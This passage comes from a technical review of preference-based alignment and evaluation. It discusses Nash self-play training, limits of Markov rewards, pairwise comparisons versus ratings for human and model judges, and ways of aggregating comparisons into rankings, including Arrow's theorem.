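| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8% |

The best variant clearly beat the baseline, but only two of the 12 beat it by more than the margin of error. The other four variants, which used an average of past models as the opponent, had win rates between 32% and 51%. Win rates also fell and then rose between weights of 0.125 and 0.375, so chance differences between training runs may be larger than the margin of error, which covers only the sampling of summaries.

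The methods also did better on the measure they were trained to improve than with an independent judge, PaLM 2. That measure combines the smaller preference model's verdicts with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Self-play led the baseline on this measure by 0.741 to 0.259, but PaLM 2 judged the baseline slightly better. Some of the lead may reflect the penalty, since the researchers trained the baseline with a different one.

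Munos and colleagues say their aim was "not to show the superiority of a method over another one", because the two approaches relied on different learned models and a fair comparison would need larger experiments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, still cites the 59.8% figure and adds that finding an equilibrium is a harder optimization problem than the one RLHF solves.

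### Self-play with simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues prove that a single agent can play both roles in the competitive two-player game used to compute a maximal lottery. The game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same strategy and learn by the same rule will always make the same changes.

Their practical method for agents works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task, producing a trajectory.
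2. A preference function compares the trajectory with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100.
3. The share of comparisons that it wins becomes its reward, which the method divides equally among the steps.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the agent.
5. The new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

The agent therefore still learns from a number. Unlike the output of a fixed reward model, this number measures success against the agent's recent behaviour, so the same trajectory may earn a high reward early in training and a low one later.

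Swamy and colleagues compared their method with a reward model in four kinds of test. They updated the reward model throughout training, which made it a stronger baseline than one fitted once at the start. Both methods used the same learning algorithm, and computer programs supplied all the preferences.

The first kind had cyclic preferences. Three groups, each with consistent preferences, voted on three options, and the researchers varied the groups' sizes. Self-play came very close to the maximal lottery each time, while training with the reward model usually ended with the agent always choosing the same option. In a harder version, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane. A run lost to any run that ended within the next 45 degrees around the centre, and ending farther from the centre was better. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles, as the symmetry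 of the task suggests, although the researchers could not calculate the exact lottery.

Those circles also show a gap between the theory and the practical method. The average of all versions of the agent provably approaches the maximal lottery, but at any one moment the robot may favour a single direction. The practical method returns the version that does best on validation data, not the average.

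In the tests with transitive preferences, the better run was the one with the higher total reward in a standard simulation. Self-play learned at least as fast as training with a reward model, which favours skipping the reward model. Greater expressiveness cannot explain this result, because a reward model can represent these preferences perfectly.

The researchers then added noise to the same preferences by reversing some at random. Self-play performed about as well as the reward model in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so random errors partly average out, while self-play uses each verdict individually. Real raters are often inconsistent, so this weakness could matter in practice. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might restore this averaging, but they did not test one.

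The last kind of test made preferences depend on the history of a run. The agent had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its earnings in the final quarter of the run below a limit. An agent that earned at a steady rate could collect at most four times the limit, so it had to earn quickly at first and then slow down to collect more. Agents trained by self-play did this consistently, while agents trained with a reward model often failed to.

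But this reward model could score only one step at a time. A score for the whole run could express the task. For example, it could equal the total reward if the agent respects the limit and a large negative number otherwise. The test therefore compares judging whole runs with scoring separate steps more than it compares preferences with scores.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the agent's current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies (rules for what the agent does in each state), as an ordering of policies, or as an ordering of trajectories. They prove that, under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

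One example is an agent on a grid that may move in any of four directions, as long as it always moves in the same one. If the agent's state is only its position, no reward makes all four acceptable policies better than every other policy. Moving left from a given square is acceptable if the agent always moves left but not if it has been moving up, and the reward for the move is the same in both cases.

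An even smaller example shows why this is impossible. Suppose an agent alternates between two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. It should take different actions in the two states, so the acceptable policies are (1, 2) and (2, 1). A policy's value is the reward it earns in the first state plus the reward it earns in the second. Therefore

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two acceptable policies are equally good and the best available, the other two must be just as good. No reward can make only the acceptable ones best.

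Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or proving that none exists. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived examples, although randomly chosen tasks may be stranger than the ones people want done.

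Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly when a scalar reward is enough. They start from preferences over histories, and over random mixtures of histories. Some score for whole histories has an expected value that reproduces these preferences if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions:

- Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
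- Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A developer can use such a score to define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the score of the history so far. This reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues prove that one more condition is necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward. Adding the same first step to two possible futures may weaken or remove the preference between them but must not reverse it, and the amount of weakening may depend only on that step.

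The task with two states breaks this condition because the agent's first action reverses the preference about its second. After action 1 in the first state, the agent should take action 2 in the second, but after action 2 it should take action 1. A developer can fix this by including the agent's earlier action in its state, since the correct reward then depends only on the present. The result of Abel and colleagues therefore applies to rewards that ignore the past, not to scores in general. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that they gave counterexamples but no rule for recognizing such tasks, which later papers supplied.

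Other goals have no suitable score even for whole histories. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximize one average subject to a limit on another. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest earnings, provided that its average safety score is not negative. Plan A earns 5 with a safety score of 1, and plan B earns 10 with a safety score of −1, so the company prefers A. It then considers tossing a coin each day to choose between one of these plans and plan C, which earns 0 with a safety score of 3. Mixed with C, plan A averages 2.5 in earnings and 2 in safety, while plan B averages 5 and 1. Both mixtures are safe enough, so the company prefers the one with B. No expected score can reproduce this reversal, because mixing with C halves the expected scores of A and B and adds the same amount to each. The company's preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate independence.

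The limits on Markov rewards matter less for chatbots than for robots, because a chatbot's reward model normally reads the prompt and the whole response and so has the history it needs. Transitivity is the more relevant condition for chatbots. Bowling and colleagues require it because they think a coherent goal cannot be cyclic. That is reasonable for one designer's goal, but the combined votes of many people can still form cycles, which is the case Munos and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues consider.

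### Later results with language models

Researchers have since developed several ways to train language models towards a Nash equilibrium. Better results from such a method are evidence for preference models only if the method uses pairwise preferences and is compared with a similar method that uses scores. The later studies described here provide only limited evidence of this kind.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) independently reimplements Direct Nash Optimization. In theory, this method rewards each response for how often people would prefer it to the current model's own responses. Estimating this directly would take a great many comparisons, so the practical version uses ratings instead. For each prompt, the model being trained writes several responses, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, writes one more. GPT-4o then rates each response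 separately against a rubric. The researchers pair responses whose ratings are far apart and train the model to favour the higher-rated one.

After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. But the practical method gets its preferences by comparing ratings, so the preferences for any one prompt cannot form a cycle, except through random variation in the ratings. Its final step is also essentially Direct Preference Optimization, a common training method that needs no separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version does not inherit the theoretical guarantees. The gains therefore show that repeated training on rated responses can work well, but they provide almost no evidence about the value of unrestricted preferences.

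In a separate set of experiments, three other changes to the procedure each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points: removing GPT-4o's own responses, no longer reusing pairs from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs that GPT-4o's response had won. Varying the number of responses the model wrote for each prompt between one and seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Each result comes from a single training run in 2024, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that judges favour models trained on their own output, and a 2025 study in which a program that always gave the same specially designed answer won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. When they replaced GPT-4o's ratings and responses with those of openly available models from the same families as the students, Llama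 kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%, so GPT-4o's possible bias towards models trained on its own output does not explain all of the improvement.

Published scores for other methods do not settle the question either. Tsai and colleagues report 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for INPO, which seeks a Nash equilibrium using a true pairwise preference model, and 44.7% for SimPO, which assumes one score per response. A method based on scores can therefore reach a similar level, but we can't tell from these results which approach adds more, because INPO started from a version of Llama 3 8B with only basic supervised training and SimPO started from the finished chat model. Tsai and colleagues also tried another Nash method, SPPO, which left the model worse than before, but they draw no conclusion from this because they had barely tuned SPPO.

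Zhang and colleagues' test of the General Preference Model is a closer comparison, but the lead over a reward model mostly disappeared after correcting for length.

A fair test must also give both methods equally fresh data. Many Nash methods collect new responses from the model as it changes, which helps whether or not the preferences fit a score. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a model trained on responses refreshed every few updates did as well as one trained on constantly refreshed responses, and much better than one trained on a fixed dataset. If a Nash method with fresh responses beats a reward model fitted once to old ones, the advantage may come entirely from the data. Swamy and colleagues avoided this problem by updating their reward model throughout training, but they trained simulated robots, not language models.

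## Asking judges for comparisons or for ratings

Tsai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response separately, then derived preferences for training from the ratings. They could instead have asked it which of two responses was better, which might have produced different preferences. When people say that preferences are more expressive, they sometimes mean that judges reveal more when they compare than when they rate. This is a claim about how judges behave, so only experiments with judges can test it.

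### What each question can reveal

Someone who rates essays out of 100 has to decide what a 70 means and keep to that standard. Judges don't need a shared scale to compare two essays. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that raters need careful training to use a scale consistently, and that even after training their scales can vary between people and from day to day.

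Comparisons can also reveal differences that are too small to show up on a rating scale. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), participants rated how pleasant ultrasound sensations felt, then compared those with similar ratings. The order of the sensations became clear only after the comparisons. However, participants had spent more time with the sensations by then, so a second round of ratings might also have helped clarify the order.

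A choice between two items provides at most one bit of information, while a rating from 1 to 100 can provide up to 6.6 bits. An analyst can also compute comparisons from ratings, but can't work out from comparisons how good each item is. Ratings may therefore seem to always contain at least as much information as comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, explain why judges' direct comparisons can be more accurate than comparisons computed from their ratings. Computed comparisons can't contain more information than the ratings do. But a judge who looks at two items together may compare them without privately rating each one and subtracting, in which case that limit doesn't apply to the direct comparison.

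### Judging search results both ways

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) compared ratings with preferences, using six experienced assessors and web pages for 51 search queries. For some queries, the assessors graded each page on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. For others, they saw two pages and chose the more relevant one. When choosing, they could reject a page as Bad but could not call the two pages equal.

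The researchers then computed preferences from the grades, choosing at random when two pages had the same grade. Assessors agreed with each other on about 74% of pairs when they compared pages directly, but on only 64% when the preferences came from grades.

The random choices account for some of this gap, because two assessors agree on only half of the pairs that coin flips decide. Carterette and colleagues therefore tried assuming higher rates of agreement on tied pairs. Direct comparisons still produced significantly more agreement overall when the assumed rate was up to about 70%, but grades produced more when it was above 80%. The assessors agreed on 74% of all pairs when they had to choose, and they probably agreed less often on close ones, so the advantage of comparing is likely to be real. However, higher agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, since two assessors can make the same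 mistake.

In another version, assessors could say that they "definitely" preferred a page. When one did, another assessor chose the same page 84% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary preferences, so the word conveyed some information about the size of the difference. But the second assessor also said "definitely" only 19% of the time. Asking how strong a preference is therefore raises the same problem as asking for ratings, because assessors may use the scale differently.

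Assessors took a median of 2.9 seconds per comparison and 6.3 seconds per grade. Comparisons still took only 3.9 seconds when a page was new, so remembering pages from earlier comparisons doesn't fully explain the difference. Similarly, people who judged computer-generated gestures in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) finished each page of questions about six seconds faster when comparing than when rating, although they showed no clear preference for either method.

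Judges compare two pages faster than they grade one, but an evaluation by comparison can still take longer because there are more pairs than pages. At these speeds, grading 15 pages takes about 95 seconds, while comparing all 105 pairs takes five minutes. The assessors' choices were transitive in over 99% of triples, so Carterette and colleagues could infer many comparisons from others. They also treated every page marked Bad as worse than the rest. Together, these steps reduced the number of comparisons to about 40, which would take 115 seconds, about 20 seconds longer than grading.

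### When comparisons are more accurate

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. The table uses the revised results in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015):

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Time when comparing | Time when rating |
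|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

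The researchers converted each worker's ratings into comparisons before measuring the error. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so the error for those tasks is how often workers disagreed. Comparisons had a lower error than ratings in every task except the taglines, but the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. In the 2014 version, the largest difference was for distances, with errors of 17% for comparisons and 46% for ratings. In the revision, the error for ratings is 20%, so the evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

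Workers finished the comparison version faster in every task. Some of the time saved may come from workers giving one answer per pair instead of one per item.

Shah and colleagues also analysed which method is better when an evaluator can ask a fixed number of questions. Suppose n questions are spread evenly over d items. A rating equals an item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_r. A comparison depends on the difference in quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_c. Ratings then give an average squared error per item of

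d × σ_r² / n

The error from comparisons depends on d and n in the same way, but also on σ_c and on how widely the qualities vary. Asking more questions therefore helps both methods equally, and the choice between them depends on the noise.

Their bounds are too loose to show at what noise level one method becomes better than the other. If qualities range from −1 to 1 and σ_c is 1, ratings must be more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the 2014 theorem guarantees that comparisons are better. For it to guarantee that ratings are better, their noise must be less than about 0.4% of the noise in comparisons.

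When there are many items, all close in quality, the same model implies that comparisons have the smaller error if σ_c² is less than about 1.27 × σ_r². A judge who privately rated both items and subtracted one rating from the other would have σ_c² = 2σ_r², so it would be better to ask that judge for ratings. Comparisons are therefore better only if judging two items together is noticeably less noisy than rating them separately and subtracting.

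The researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values. Comparisons recovered the order better than ratings in all three tasks they analysed. Kendall's τ with the true order was 0.28 for comparisons and 0.13 for ratings of spelling mistakes, 0.51 and 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.55 and 0.09 for distances. The 0.09 is doubtful, because an error rate of 20% for individual ratings would correspond to a τ of about 0.6, but the 2015 paper repeats it from 2014. For spelling mistakes, ratings estimated the values themselves about as well as comparisons did.

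Shah and colleagues advise evaluators to try both comparisons and ratings on a few items with known answers and measure the noise in each. This is more useful than a general rule because the results vary so much between tasks.

### Misleading answers and model judges

In 2024, several researchers argued that language models, too, judge better when they compare. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, found that models used rating scales differently from people, for instance by giving some scores too often. Adjusting the models' ratings to match how often people gave each score reduced the average error from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries. They concluded that models and people disagree about what deserves a given score, and proposed sorting texts by pairwise comparisons instead, which they report worked significantly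 better than scoring. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a similar result from search, where asking a model which of two documents was more relevant improved rankings by more than 10% on average over judging documents separately.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the answers. They tested judges on two datasets with human verdicts. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones:

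| Judge | Misleading answers, rating | Misleading answers, comparing | Ordinary answers, rating | Ordinary answers, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

All four judges did better by rating when the answers were misleading and by comparing when they were ordinary. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and did about 13 points better by rating on both datasets.

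GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it compared misleading answers, so the answers' appearance pushed it toward the wrong choice. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers together draws attention to obvious differences, such as length or tone. They also read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaws in the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it.

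The reversal between the datasets may partly reflect how the researchers handled ratings. For the misleading answers, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that gave a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 would produce a rating of 4.4, so exact ties are rare. For MT-Bench, they used the score the judge wrote. Two answers that both received a 4 therefore tied, and the tie counted as an error whenever people preferred one of them. Finer scores might have reduced the advantage of comparisons on MT-Bench.

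Jeong and colleagues propose a combined method, PRePair. The judge first assesses each answer without seeing the other, then reads both answers and both assessments and chooses one. Across six judges, PRePair was on average 11 percentage points more accurate than ordinary comparison when answers were misleading. Writing the assessments with both answers in view helped much less for most judges, so assessing each answer separately seems to matter. On ordinary answers, PRePair did about as well as comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but two to three points worse for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

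Stronger judges gained less. For GPT-4o, PRePair added only 0.3 points with misleading answers, and the gap between rating and comparing was less than two points, or six pairs. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the problem may be smaller with current models, at least for misleading answers of this kind.

When a judge compares answers, evaluators often check its consistency by reversing the order of the answers or looking for cycles in its preferences. *Who can we trust?* (2026) finds systematic position bias in models' stated probabilities and corrects it before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, warn that such checks are a poor guide to whether a judge ranks texts correctly. Judges are mostly inconsistent about texts of similar quality, where a mistake only swaps neighbours in the ranking. Confusing a very good text with a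 very bad one distorts the ranking far more, but happens too rarely to affect the checks much. In a simulation and on two sets of texts that people had rated, position bias, transitivity and pairwise agreement correlated only weakly with ranking accuracy.

### Errors that favour one system

The number of errors a judge makes matters less if they cancel out. von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, measure how far a judge's errors favour one of two systems, treating human verdicts as correct. A system's margin is its number of wins minus its number of losses. For systems A and B, the Favi-Score is

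Φ = (judge's margin for A − human margin for A) / number of errors

Mistaking a loss for a win changes the margin by 2, while mistaking a tie for a win, or a loss for a tie, changes it by 1. The score therefore ranges from −2 to 2. It is positive if the errors favour A and zero if they balance.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of outputs and prefer A in 48 and B in 52. Two judges then assess the same pairs:

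| | A wins | B wins | Errors in favour of A | Errors in favour of B | Favi-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 52 | | | |
| Judge 1 | 58 | 42 | 10 | 0 | (16 + 4)/10 = 2 |
| Judge 2 | 48 | 52 | 15 | 15 | (−4 + 4)/30 = 0 |

Judge 1 agrees with people on 90% of the pairs but picks the wrong system, while Judge 2 agrees on only 70% and picks the right one. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would choose Judge 1, the worse judge for this purpose. But the Favi-Score alone can also mislead, because it is an average per error. A judge that made one such mistake in a thousand verdicts would also score 2, although the mistake would hardly matter. Von Däniken and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

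Asking for ratings does not prevent favoritism. The researchers converted scores from COMET-22, an automated metric for translations, into preferences. When people compared two systems, they preferred the first system's translations in 24.1% of cases and the second's in 18.6%, with ties in the rest. The COMET-22 figures were 57.5% and 42.2%, with almost no ties. The same system came out ahead, but its margin nearly tripled, from 5.5 to 15.3 percentage points, so a significance test based on COMET-22 would greatly overstate the evidence that this system is better.

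### Recovering accuracy rankings from comparisons

Comparisons are most useful when nobody knows the correct answers, but then they are also hard to check. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) therefore used five benchmarks with known answers and hid those answers from the judge. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write full answers. They then showed the judge each question with two models' answers and asked which answer it was more confident was correct.

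The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to between 5,000 and 115,000 comparisons per benchmark and ranked 10 to 27 models. As a baseline, they had the same judge grade each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the models' true accuracy, measured by Kendall's τ. SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, was the hardest benchmark for most of the judges:

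| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | SimpleQA, comparing | SimpleQA, grading | Mean of five benchmarks, comparing | Mean of five benchmarks, grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

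The comparisons recovered much of the accuracy ranking. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, about 20% were, or 11 of 55 pairs. Remeli and Hardt write in their abstract that Spearman's rank correlation exceeded 0.9, but it can't have done so on SimpleQA with that many pairs reversed among 11 models.

They also conclude that comparing is much better than grading when the judge is weak. The averages support this for phi-4 but show little difference for the other judges. On the four benchmarks other than SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b did slightly better when grading. On SimpleQA, Gemma did much better when grading than when comparing, although it called 91% of attempted answers correct. The few it rejected happened to come mostly from the least accurate models.

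SimpleQA may not be an entirely fair test of the two questions. Phi-4 graded most non-answers as incorrect, which penalized models that admitted they didn't know. The researchers removed pairs containing non-answers before fitting the comparisons, so this problem did not affect them. The graders also had to choose one of three labels, and they might have ranked the models better by estimating the probability that each answer was correct.

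In almost 58% of the pairs, both answers were correct or both were incorrect. Yet when Remeli and Hardt used these pairs alone, the average τ fell only from 0.80 to 0.68. Something other than correctness must have helped the judge identify the more accurate model.

One such clue was echo, where a model fails to stop after its answer and repeats itself or invents further questions. In an experiment with o3 as the judge, the researchers added echo to one answer in each of 500 pairs. Adding it to answer A reduced A's win rate from 65% to 29%, and adding it to B raised A's win rate to 81%. When only one answer was correct, echo had no clear effect, but with just 108 such pairs, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

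Echo was a useful clue to accuracy because less accurate models produced more of it. Their developers could remove it without making any answers more accurate, and comparisons would then reveal less about accuracy. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse answer looks better, and comparing answers made the judges less accurate. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for length, formatting and a preference for models from the judge's own family changed the rankings little. But they did not test models trained to win comparisons, so their result doesn't show that the rankings would withstand deliberate manipulation.

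The researchers also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Restoring such models on a set of school mathematics problems lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82. It remains unknown whether comparisons track quality as well on open-ended tasks, which have no list of correct answers.

### Choosing a question

Comparisons are a good choice when an evaluator only needs to know which of several similar outputs is best, especially if the judges have no training in a rating scale. Comparing the outputs with each other doesn't show whether any of them is good enough, which requires a rating or another absolute judgment.

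An evaluator can also ask for both ratings and comparisons. In the ultrasound experiment, participants rated every sensation but compared only pairs whose ratings differed by less than two points. This gives a rough level for every item and limits the comparisons to cases where the ratings are least informative. PRePair instead has a model judge assess each answer separately before comparing them.

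A small trial can show whether comparisons or ratings suit a particular judge better. It should include pairs of clearly different quality, as Brocai and Becker's findings suggest, and some answers that look better than they are. The evaluator can then check whether the judge's errors favour one system. No trial is needed if a fixed rule can compare the outputs from logs.

If comparisons turn out to be more accurate, the evaluator can still publish one score per system, as Remeli and Hardt did.

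## From many comparisons to a ranking or a decision

People who consult an evaluation usually want to know which system is best, or whether one is good enough to use. A table of pairwise win rates doesn't directly show either, so evaluators have to combine the comparisons. Their method determines how much of the extra information in the pairwise results they keep.

Most evaluators fit Bradley–Terry scores. Chiang and colleagues fit them to votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors, and Diaz fits them to comparisons of agents' trajectories. Diaz's preference functions can return any value Δ between −1 and 1, so he first converts each value into a share of a win, (Δ + 1)/2. A preference of 1/3 gives one agent two thirds of a win and the other one third, and a tie gives each half.

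In Diaz's data, every agent attempts every task, so each pair has the same number of comparisons and Bradley–Terry ranks agents by total wins. The three agents in the milestone example each beat one rival by 1/3 and lose to the other by 1/3, so each collects 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 win and all three receive the same score. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the three beat one another in a cycle. Success rate would also have tied them, since all three completed the task.

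Fitting scores removes the cycles but keeps much of the detail that a cruder metric discards. An agent that often finishes slightly sooner than its rivals wins more comparisons and ranks higher, even if success rate can't separate them. This is why Diaz's rankings were more consistent between half-samples under most of his preferences than under success rate, although both kinds of ranking use one number per agent.

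### Averages and paired results

Evaluators who already have a score for every output also have to choose how to combine them. They usually average each system's scores. Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, propose counting which system scored higher on each test item and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these wins. In the following constructed example, the two methods disagree about two translation systems:

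| Text | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | B |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | B |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | B |
| 5 | 55 | 10 | A |
| Mean | 31 | 30 | |

A has the higher mean, but B wins on four of the five texts, so the Bradley–Terry model gives B an 80% chance of beating A. Peyrard and colleagues object that the mean ignores which scores belong to the same text. If A's five scores were assigned to the texts in reverse order, its mean would still be 31, but it would win on two texts, lose on two and tie on one.

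They reanalysed 296 evaluations of systems for summarization, translation, image captioning and dialogue, using 18 metrics. The choice of method often changed the result:

| Methods compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Evaluations with a different best system | Evaluations with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
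| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |

The paper's abstract gives about 30% as the share of evaluations in which the best system changed, but the share is 40% when Bradley–Terry scores replace the mean. Larger test sets reduced the disagreement only up to a point, which suggests that it isn't due only to chance and that the methods measure partly different things.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend the paired method. They argue that anyone who trusts the mean over the number of wins must believe that the better system does worse on most of the test. If a few hard items matter more than the rest, they say, the test should contain more of them. But a representative test contains few disasters because disasters are rare in use. If B's translation of text 5 misleads a patient about a dose, four slightly better translations don't make up for it. Adding more such texts would give the disaster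 its proper weight but misrepresent how often it happens.

Their simulations also favour the paired method, which recovered the true order of the systems when a small share of the scores were outliers. However, they created these outliers by shuffling scores among the systems, so it was correct to ignore a large difference in the simulations, but it would be wrong if the difference were real.

An evaluator can also compare means while accounting for the pairing. A paired t-test does this by estimating uncertainty from the differences on each item. In Peyrard and colleagues' data, it found significant differences in 41% of system pairs, compared with 35% for the sign test, which counts wins. Counting wins therefore had less discriminative power in these data, although it had an advantage among Diaz's nearly identical agents.

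Paired methods can also disagree with one another. When Peyrard and colleagues used Elo ratings instead of Bradley–Terry scores, the best system changed in 38% of the evaluations, almost as often as when they used the mean. Elo updates ratings after each comparison, so the result can depend on the order of the test items, which is usually arbitrary.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that global and pairwise scores each have advantages. In one test, nine models estimated the probability that an online comment was toxic. In each comparison between two models, the one whose estimate was closer to the correct label won. The resulting Bradley–Terry ranking put the least accurate model, XGBoost, first and had a correlation of −0.23 with the ranking by accuracy.

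XGBoost always answered exactly 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it beat a model that had given the correct label a probability of 98%. The size of its error when it was wrong did not affect the comparison. After the researchers rounded every model's answers to 0 or 1, the correlation rose to 0.93, even though 88% of the comparisons became ties. The accuracy figures are approximate because the researchers did not have the correct labels for the test data and used the majority vote of the nine models instead.

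In another test, Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the texts written by six systems. Two metrics based on how many edits a text needs ranked most of the damaged versions near the bottom. The Bradley–Terry ranking and the ranking by chrF, a metric based on matching sequences of characters, changed little. Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that comparisons can identify promising systems even when those systems make rare but serious errors. This helps developers who can fix the errors but is dangerous for customers who have to use the system as it is. They advise evaluators to filter out such cases or to use several metrics.

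They recommend comparisons when quality is hard to define, as it is for much written text, and ordinary metrics when the measure is clear or some models give much more confident predictions than others. They tested only three datasets, and most of the systems in those datasets predate current language models.

### Arrow's theorem

A ranking built from comparisons can also change when another system joins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose that two or more voters each rank at least three options, and that a rule must turn any such set of rankings into a single ranking. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

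- If every voter ranks X above Y, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank X against Y, and not on where they place other options.
- No single voter determines the final ranking regardless of what the others want.

In an evaluation, each task acts as a voter that ranks the systems. Suppose that on three tasks the order is A, B, C, and on two tasks it is B, C, A. With only A and B in the evaluation, A wins 3–2 and comes first. With C included, the total wins are:

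| System | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | | 2 |

Every pair has been compared five times, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks by total wins and puts B first, with seven wins to A's six. B won all five of its comparisons with C, while A won only three. The fitted probability that A beats B falls from 60% to about 42%, although no result between them has changed.

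Peyrard and colleagues searched their data for cases where adding a third system reversed the order of the other two, and found none once they used more than ten test items. Such reversals may be rare in large evaluations, though a developer who can choose which systems to enter might produce one deliberately. Comparing systems only two at a time avoids reversals, but with three or more systems the results may form a cycle.

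Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages because it covers only rules that use the order of the options on each task. A's mean score doesn't depend on whether C took the test, so adding or removing C can't reverse the order of A and B. But the evaluator has to assume that ten points on one task are worth the same as ten points on another. If the evaluator rejects that assumption and uses only the order, the theorem applies again.

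### Voting rules and Nash averaging

Different voting rules fail Arrow's conditions in different ways, so an evaluator can choose which failure to accept. Copeland's rule, which ranks systems by the number of rivals they beat, puts A first in the five-task example with or without C. But the rule treats a 3–2 win like a 5–0 win. It can also change the order of two systems when a third is added. In Condorcet's cycle of three voters, it ties A, B and C, but it ranks A ahead of B if C is removed.

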